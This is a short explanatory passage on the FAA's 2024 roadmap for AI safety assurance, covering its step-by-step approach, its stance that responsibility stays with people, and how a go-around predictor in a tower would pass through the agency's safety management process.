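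In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours introducing AI step by step within existing safety processes. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility should stay with the people who design and use it. The roadmap sets no specific requirements for go-around predictors. A predictor in an FAA tower would go through the agency's safety management process, in which staff analyse the hazards of a change and monitor its effects.
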